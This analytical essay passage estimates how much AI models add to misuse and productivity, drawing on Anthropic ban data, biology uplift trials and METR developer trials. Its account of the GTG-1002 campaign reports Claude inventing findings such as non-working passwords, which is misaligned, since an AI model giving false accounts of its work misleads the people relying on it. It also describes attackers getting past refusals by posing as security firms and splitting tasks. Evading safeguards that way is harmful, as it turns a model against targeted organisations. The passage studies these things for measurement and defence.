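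Larger collections of cases have the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

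Better detection could explain the whole rise only if it had improved much more for higher-risk accounts than for low-risk ones. Suppose 400 higher-risk and 800 low-risk accounts were active in each half of the year, and Anthropic caught a quarter of each group in the first half. A third of the accounts it caught would then be higher-risk. To reach 56% in the second half with no change in misuse, it would have to catch 64% of the higher-risk accounts while still catching a quarter of the low-risk ones. An improvement that large seems unlikely in six months, but the researchers chose accounts with plenty of detail, which could have had a similar effect. Some of the rise is probably real, but how much is very uncertain.

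### Bans and missing cases

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
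| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last six months, but misuse almost certainly didn't rise that much. Since at least January 2026, Anthropic's stated reasons for bans have included violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions, so closing more accounts in unsupported countries would raise the count without any change in misuse. The higher share of successful appeals suggests that Anthropic was also banning more people by mistake, although it may have become more lenient on appeal. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate what share of accounts it banned.

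Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases rose similarly. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content for the first half of 2025, when it only compared uploads with known material. Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 for the second half and also mentioned classifiers. In the first half of 2026 there were 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from matching known material and only 2,018 from a classifier for new material. That classifier therefore explains little of the latest increase. More users, more uploads or wider scanning could each explain the rest.

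A developer's counts miss some misuse even when its classifier labels every conversation correctly. People can spread a harmful project over several accounts so that no single conversation looks harmful, and correcting for classifier error doesn't fix this. A count of people misusing the system can also be too high, because one person with 20 banned accounts can look like 20 people.

People can also do part of the harmful work with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operations use different companies' models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after OpenAI disrupted it, and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. If a banned user moves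 to a competitor, the first company's count falls but total harmful use stays the same. If two companies report the same operation, adding their counts counts that operation twice.

Comparing the cases that different sources find could give a rough estimate of how many a developer misses. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company learns of suspicious activity from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Suppose the tools find 100 operations in a year and partners independently report 20, of which the tools had already found 10. The tools then seem to catch about half of all operations, which implies a total of about 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate would probably be too low, because operations that are hard for Anthropic's tools to detect are likely to be hard for its partners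 to detect too.

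## Estimating how much a model adds to misuse

Even a complete count of the people misusing a model wouldn't show how much harm the model adds, because some of them would have done the same harm with other tools. Write $N$ for the number of attempts at some kind of harm in a year, $p$ for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ for the average damage when it does. If the subscript 1 stands for a world with the model and 0 for the same world without it, the added harm is

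$$\Delta H = N_1 p_1 h_1 - N_0 p_0 h_0.$$

Suppose that without the model, fraudsters would make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, taking $10,000 with each success, for $500,000 of harm. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 7% of the time, for $1,050,000. The model adds $550,000, making total harm 2.1 times what it would have been, although attempts rose by half and the success rate by two percentage points. The developer could catch 300 of these fraudsters using its model whether the model doubled the harm or they had switched to it from another tool and did no better.

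### What the records show

Usage data contain only part of $N_1$, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. $N_1$ also includes every attempt that the company didn't detect, even those made without AI.

The records sometimes contain hints about $p_1$. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them, a success rate of at least a third. This is one of the most notable cases the company found, so the typical rate is probably lower.

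Developers usually need outside evidence to estimate damage, because they can't see what an operation does with material after it leaves their platform. Anthropic's report describes a French advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little observable engagement. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people, because it could broadcast on a radio station that the Wagner Group had funded since 2017. Ranking the two operations by how much Claude wrote for them could easily make the less harmful one look worse.

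The records never contain $p_0$, the success rate the same people would have had without the model. They occasionally show which tool people would have used instead. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving researchers in countries where Claude isn't available sent the requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. For those researchers, $p_0$ is the success rate with the competitor's model, though Anthropic can't see how much that model helped them.

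Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Speed and scale mostly affect the number of attempts, while depth is more closely related to damage. The company thinks that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so more targets become worth attacking. If so, $N$ would rise while the average damage might fall. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

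### Which baseline to use

The value of $p_0$ depends on what people have in the world without the model.

| What people have instead | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The internet but no AI | How much do language models add altogether? |
| The tools of a fixed year, such as 2023 | How much has AI added since then? |
| The developer's previous model | What does this upgrade change? |
| Rival companies' models | What would this developer prevent by holding its model back? |
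| Openly downloadable models | How much harm would remain possible if every company refused to help? |

As with the pace of research, comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large total increase. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed without AI, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by a quarter, to 5%, 6.2%, 7.8%, 9.8% and 12.2%. No release adds more than 2.4 percentage points, but together they triple the success rate. If two companies took turns releasing these models, each could truthfully report that its latest model added little to what people could already use, and neither would report the 8.2-point total.

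There is still a good case for counting only what a new release adds. A developer deciding whether to release a model should care about the harm its decision would change. If anyone can download a model that gives a success rate of 11.5%, withholding one that gives 12.2% lowers the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points, and it denies the new model to everyone with a legitimate use for it. Attributing the full increase since before AI to every release would count the same harm repeatedly. If five developers had equally good models and each reported an increase of 8.2 points, their reports would total 41 points.

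The argument is weaker when the existing tool is the developer's own previous model, because the developer could restrict that one too. It also assumes that would-be attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A rival's model may refuse them, and the rival may ban them or tighten its safeguards later, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A fair rival baseline would therefore be the help people get from the rival's model with its safeguards on. The increment seems the right figure for a decision about one release, but a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs the total, as does a company whose safety threshold is defined by a level of capability.

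Anthropic says in the Claude Mythos Preview card that it measures biological uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Using a fixed year means the measure includes all the uplift since then. But this baseline gets harder to test against every year, because a trial would have to give its control group an old model or block the AI that is now found throughout the web.

### GTG-1002

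Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes a much-disputed claim about misuse. The company detected an operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

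Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work independently and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made several requests a second, too fast for a person to have typed instructions for each one. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it.

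Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, people did 3–5% of the work by time. By number of requests, their share would be close to zero. Anthropic also sees only what happened in Claude. If it recorded 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, it would put Claude's share at 90%. But if the group spent another 50 hours elsewhere, building its attack software and studying the stolen data, Claude's share would be 60%.

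As with AI's share of code, even an accurate figure for AI's share of the operation wouldn't measure uplift. The operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and an ordinary network scanner also sends requests much faster than a person can. A hacker who leaves a scan running for an hour has automated nearly all of that hour's work without any AI. The added harm depends on what GTG-1002 would have done without Claude. In this invented illustration, "a handful" means four successful break-ins.

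| What the group would have done without Claude | Break-ins without Claude | Break-ins Claude added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the same 30 targets with more staff | 4 | 0 |
| Attacked only the 10 most valuable targets | 2 | 2 |
| Not attacked at all | 0 | 4 |

Claude's share of the work is 80–90% in every row. For a well-resourced state group, the first two rows are more plausible than the last. The group might even have done better with more staff, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. People had to check the results. Claude's share of the work presumably includes the time it spent on these false findings.

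Anthropic suggested a baseline but didn't measure one. According to Fortune (2025), the company said the work "would have taken vast amounts of time for a human team". That may well be true of a team working by hand, but the group's realistic alternative was a team of skilled people with good automated tools. Nobody has published an estimate of how long such a team would have needed.

Security researchers mostly objected to the quality of the evidence. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders recognize an attack. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and added that Anthropic gave no hint of how it identified the group. Without such traces, outsiders can't look for the attack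 in the victims' own records, so they have to take both the 80–90% figure and the number of break-ins on trust. The Stack also quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, who told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him. That claim is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't bear on whether the estimate is right.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else gets. According to Anthropic, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This explains why Claude refused less often, but not why it would be more competent for them than for others. It may not have been more competent, since the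 attackers succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets.

Other researchers argued that AI agents didn't automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. This objection concerns $p_0$ and matters most for uplift. Anthropic's later report supports part of it, since none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. But Anthropic argues that AI has changed how much labour an attack takes, and says that even a year earlier, campaigns like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled operators. If that is right, AI probably added more to the hacktivist's campaign than to GTG-1002's, because one person without a team could have done much less without it. In the formula, the hacktivist's $N_0$ may have been close to zero.

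### A trial with novices

Trials can measure $p_0$ directly by giving some participants the model and others only the baseline tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five laboratory tasks that together model how researchers make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory, and no instruction apart from safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

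The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

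The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

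Other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. In an unplanned analysis that pooled data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The pooled ratio for the three core tasks was 1.32.

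As a rough guide, if an attempt has a 6.6% chance of success without AI, a ratio of 1.42 would raise that chance by 2.8 percentage points. The low end of the interval would lower it by 1.7 points, and the high end would raise it by 10.7.

The trial can't measure the effect on $N$, because the researchers recruited the participants and paid them by the hour. Outside a trial, AI might have its greatest effect on people who would otherwise never have started. There is a hint of this in the results, since more people in the AI group began the tasks. If AI doubled the number of serious attempts and made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, expected harm would be 2.8 times as high, but a trial that measured success rates perfectly would find only the 1.42-fold increase.

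The trial also gives reason to be cautious about users' own reports of how much AI helped them. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used AI more heavily didn't do better at cell culture, so a long transcript is weak evidence of a large uplift.

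Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the real task would be harder. But models have improved since mid-2025, and people are getting better at using them. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the novices and models in this trial, and a later trial could well find a higher ratio.

### Trials with biologists

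The trials in the card for Claude Mythos Preview used trained people and a more recent model, but they tested only what participants could write. In one trial, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training and no weapons expertise up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

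| Group | Participants | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | Higher than with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only control group, but the written results don't give the control group's mean. The earlier trial with Opus 4.5 had its own control group of 11. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned participants to tools at random, so the groups may also have differed in skill.

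Critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, a reduction of 2.3, or about a third. The reduction is only 1.3 when Mythos Preview is compared with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been less helpful than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a few strong biologists could produce a difference of this size. The improvement since Opus 4.6 is therefore much less certain than the drop from 6.6 to 4.3 makes it look.

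No participant in any group wrote a complete protocol. The best attempts with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Every protocol would have failed if followed as written, so $p$ was zero with either model. Having fewer errors matters only if somebody can find and fix the rest. If a person has the same independent chance $q$ of fixing each error, the chance of fixing all of them is $q^{6.6}$ for an average protocol with Opus 4.6 and $q^{4.3}$ with Mythos Preview.

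| Chance of fixing each error | All fixed, Opus 4.6 | All fixed, Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 1.3 |

The newer model raises the weaker person's chances by a larger factor but the expert's by more percentage points. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, which suggests that the biologists added little to the written protocol. People with less training might therefore get a protocol of similar quality, though they would be worse at noticing its errors.

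In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed, and judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. Anthropic describes no control group, so the trial can show only whether people with the model reached a given standard.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model adds nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These ratings have the same weakness as staff surveys. Several experts thought the model helped most in areas the user knew little about, but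 one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

### Trial participants and real users

The people in these trials differ in several ways from those in the biology cases in Anthropic's September report.

| | Hong and colleagues | Protocol trial | Biology cases in the misuse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly undergraduates | PhD-level biologists | Working scientists |
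| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 16 hours | From about an hour to several weeks |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Model without safeguards | Classifiers on, with attempts to evade them |
| Result | Laboratory work | A written protocol | Mostly plans, analysis and grant applications |

The scientists in the misuse report most resemble the PhD-level biologists, but they were working on their own subjects, often with an institution's support. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to representing a novice trying to make a known weapon, and none of the five cases involved such a person. The records may miss these novices, so a low count of them doesn't show that the trial is irrelevant. But when few of a developer's cases involve novices, it can't simply multiply the trial's result by its number of cases.

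In an invented example, a developer's records contain attempts by 200 novices and 20 trained people. Trials show that the model raises the success rate from 1% to 1.4% for novices and from 10% to 15% for trained people. The model then adds 0.8 successes among the novices and 1.0 among the trained people, or 1.8 in total. Applying the novices' increase to everyone would give 0.9. If 50 of the novices would never have tried without the model, the total rises to 2.3. If the developer also detected only half of the attempts in each group, the total doubles to 4.6.

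No developer appears to have published a calculation like this. Anthropic comes closest in the case of a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic read the exchanges, considered what those models could do in evaluations, and concluded that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. This assessment combines usage data with evidence about capability, but it is a qualitative judgement, and nobody observed how the researcher would have managed without Claude.

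A developer could improve the estimate by using its records to design the trials. It could recruit working scientists instead of students, let them work for weeks, leave the safeguards on, and give the control group the downloadable models that blocked users turn to. The trial would then estimate $p_1$ and $p_0$ for people like those in the records. It would still need harmless tasks and willing participants, so it couldn't measure how many people would attempt misuse because the model was available.

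## Checking estimates against experiments

In the biology trial, the control group's success rate supplied the baseline. A productivity trial can supply the baseline that usage data lacks. If a coin flip decides which tasks someone may use AI for, the two sets of tasks are equally hard on average. The time people spend on the tasks without AI is then a good estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken without it, so neither the staff nor a model judge has to guess.

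### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other work they wanted to do, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly decided whether to allow AI for it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free not to use AI.

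The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks equal only on average, and here the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Their raw average time was 34% longer. Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty by fitting

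$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log \hat T_i + e_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, and $\hat T_i$ is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The term $\beta$ captures the effect of AI. Because the developers made their forecasts before METR assigned the tasks, the assignment couldn't have influenced them.

The slowdown held up in most of the checks. It was 21% among developers who finished everything METR assigned them. In 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI wasn't allowed, METR found only three cases of someone using it. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean they did more within each task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the others.

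The developers' expertise seems to explain part of the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and they relied on knowledge of the code that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A newcomer to the same projects might well have been faster with AI. Most of the work also took place in February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown applies to the tools of that time.

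### Why the gap is not a correction factor

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about how AI affected the time they took, and doing about 15 tasks each hardly changed their minds. One possible reason is that working with AI was less tiring. Some developers said it took less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

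A survey can therefore be wrong about whether AI helps at all, even when the respondents have just done the work. There is more than one way to correct later surveys for the same error. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a speedup factor of 1.25. The measured factor was 1/1.19, or 0.84, so the factor they believed in was about 1.5 times the measured one. They were also wrong by 39 percentage points of the time without AI. Both descriptions fit the trial, but they lead to very different corrections of the speedup factors that Anthropic's staff have reported.

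| Reported factor | Divided by 1.5 | With 39 points of time added back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (August 2025) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 (latest internal model) | 8 | 2.1 |

The trial gives no reason to prefer either column. Given its confidence interval, the overestimate could also be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7 times, and any difference between the developers and Anthropic's staff would add to that uncertainty.

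The questions also differed. METR asked developers how long particular tasks took, while Anthropic asked staff about their productivity, and some staff probably counted work they would never have done by hand. Counting that work isn't a mistake about speed, so correcting for such mistakes won't remove its effect. People who haven't done a task by hand for months may also be worse at judging how long it would take than the trial's developers, who were still doing nearly half of their tasks without AI.

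Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers of up to 12 as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. This seems better than applying a fixed discount, since the trial is a reason to give survey answers less weight but doesn't provide a better number.

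### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, used the same design with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first two rows also aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the ten developers who returned were those still willing to do half of their tasks without AI.

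METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but a few missing tasks can still matter a lot if they are long. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. In a hypothetical case, this developer has two of those long tasks and eight ordinary ones, which take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 with it. If only the ordinary tasks enter the trial, AI saves 5% of the time. Across all ten, it cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%.

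But the 20 hours is a developer's guess, and the first trial showed how unreliable such guesses can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found that AI gave a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, so their expectations had some predictive value. The withheld tasks probably have larger gains than the submitted ones, though perhaps far smaller than the tenfold gains that developers imagine.

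Task selection may have affected the 2025 trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe as neat tasks, though AI might have helped more with those.

Differences between projects may also explain why trials disagree. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) compare METR's slowdown with field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. They conjecture that AI raises productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. METR's follow-up offers a rough test, because its 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones. If the conjecture is right,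 they should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals for the two estimates overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against the conjecture. A proper test would randomly assign AI use to the same developers on both new and old projects.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Every participant had the same task, to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

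A fixed task also stops people from choosing work that suits AI. But the result covers only one task, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure. An agent can try a change, time it and try again, which it can't do when the job is to decide what a disappointing experiment means. The 1.8 is also the speedup from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, and the pilot doesn't measure the speedup from either model relative to no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they were without AI, for example, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast.

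The pilot can be roughly compared with what staff say about successive models. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 multiplied their productivity by a mean of 2.5 and a median of 2, and their later answers imply a factor of about 6 for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a single underlying model, according to Michels and colleagues. The surveys therefore imply that the newer model made staff 2.4 to 3 times as productive as Opus 4.6 did, compared with 1.8 in the pilot. The respondents, work and questions all differ, so both figures could be right. But the surveys' figure is 1.3 to 1.7 times the pilot's, which is about as large as the 2025 gap between what people believed and what was measured. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that staff compare two models more accurately than they remember work without AI.

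### What trials leave out

METR's first two trials recorded a separate time for each task, which works badly when people run several agents at once. Some developers in the follow-up found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. For example, two tasks might take an hour each by hand, but with an agent, each might need 10 minutes of instructions and then 40 minutes of the agent working alone. A developer who set up the second task while the first was running would finish both within an hour.

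| What the developer records | Time for both tasks | Speedup over 120 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of each task, added together | 100 minutes | 1.2 |
| Time until both tasks are done | 60 minutes | 2 |
| Time spent giving instructions | 20 minutes | 6 |

The last row counts time roughly as METR's transcript study did. The first row is what a trial records if developers time each task separately and include the waiting. Amy Deng, who ran the transcript study, suggests that future trials let people work on several issues at once, or give them issues large enough to divide between agents.

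The list of tasks can also favour working by hand. About half of the tasks in the 2025 trial were already on the projects' public lists, and the two-hour limit meant tasks were "sampled from the small end", as one developer put it. Such a list leaves out projects that people would start only because agents make them practical. This omission keeps unneeded dashboards from inflating the result, but it also excludes any valuable new work.

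People may need months to learn how to work with AI, and most trials are too short to show it. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer recorded as having more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had also used Cursor for more than 100 hours, and including them reduces the gain to roughly zero. Neither result is strong evidence, because 50 hours is little more than one working week, and a company may take much longer to reorganize its testing and reviewing around agents.

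Some omissions make trials too favourable to AI. METR counted the time a developer spent fixing a change after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. It did not count the reviewer's time. If AI lets developers write more code that colleagues must check, a trial that times only the author will leave out the extra time spent on review.

Transcript estimates mostly err upwards, since people choose which tasks to give AI and the judge tends to overestimate how long the tasks would take by hand. METR's follow-up trial implies speedups of 1.04 and 1.22 for its two groups of open-source developers, while transcripts from METR's own staff gave factors from 2.1 to 11.6. The developers and staff did different work, so the trial and transcript figures are not necessarily lower and upper limits on the true speedup for either. Even if they were, a range from 1.04 to 11.6 would be of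 little use to a company deciding whether its research pace has doubled.

### Experiments on a developer's own staff

An AI company has one advantage over METR in running experiments because it employs the participants. It can make a trial part of the job, so the keenest AI users can't opt out. Google ran an internal trial in 2024. Becker and colleagues list its result as 21% faster with AI, on an artificial task and with unnamed models. The tools are long out of date, but the trial shows that a large company can randomly assign AI to its own engineers.

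A company could estimate how much its current output depends on AI by withdrawing access from randomly chosen employees for a few weeks. Because they would lose access for all their work, they couldn't exempt particular tasks from the experiment. METR points out that randomizing by person gives less precise results than randomizing by task, so the company would need many participants. The lost output would also be expensive. If AI doubles an engineer's output, withdrawing it from 25 of 500 engineers for a month reduces that month's engineering output by 2.5%, and the loss grows with the uplift.

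People would also find ways around the withdrawal. Putting off a large job until access returns would make AI look more useful than it is, while asking a colleague to run an agent would make it look less useful. Counting output for several weeks after access returns would catch the postponed work, and the company could check its logs for agents run on a colleague's behalf.

Releasing a new model to different teams at different times would be less disruptive, because nobody loses a tool they already have. Suppose one team gets the model in March and another in May. By April, the first team has gone from 20 finished experiments a week to 30, and the second from 20 to 24. A before-and-after comparison of the first team would attribute the whole 50% increase to the model, but the second team's progress suggests that a 20% increase would have happened anyway. The estimated effect is 30/24 = 1.25,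 or a 25% gain over the previous model. This estimate is valid only if the two teams' output would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That may not be true if a company gives new models first to the teams that most want them, so it should choose the order at random.

Even then, work that passes between teams can bias the comparison. If the second team spends time reviewing the first team's extra code, it slows down, and the comparison overstates the model's benefit. If the second team would otherwise have completed 26 experiments, the true gain would be 15%.

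*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used staggered timing on a much larger scale. It compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and calendar entries. The timing wasn't random, because firms chose when to adopt, and a firm might buy AI tools just as it begins an ambitious project. The study's advantage is that it follows the work beyond the person who wrote the code. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7 days to 10.5. A trial that stopped timing when the author submitted the change would have found a gain without measuring this delay.

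Outages can serve as natural experiments because staff can't choose when they occur. A company can use them to estimate what it loses in the first hours without AI, but much of that loss may be work that people do a few days later, as in the study of blockchain traders. An outage also tends to affect everyone in the company at once, which leaves no comparison group, and it may be more likely on busy days, when demand for computing power is high. The company could compare heavy AI users with light ones on the same day, although light users may also be stuck waiting for a heavy user's results.

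A company can also offer staff money, or something else they value, to give up access to AI. The smallest offer someone accepts measures what AI is worth to them, including both the work it makes possible and the work it speeds up. OpenAI has asked researchers a hypothetical version of this question. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post with the same title as its September announcement, reports what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

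These answers imply a much smaller uplift than most staff surveys. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as the full team without agents, each person is worth about 1.7 people without AI. The answer about computing power can go into Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research. The researchers are indifferent when

$$L^{0.55} \times 0.7^{0.45} = 1,$$

which gives a staff speedup $L$ of about 1.3. Both results are close to Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 for Anthropic and far from 4 or 12. They rest on hypothetical answers, though, and three months may be too short for a loss of agents to do its full damage. Researchers may also have been reluctant to offer up colleagues.

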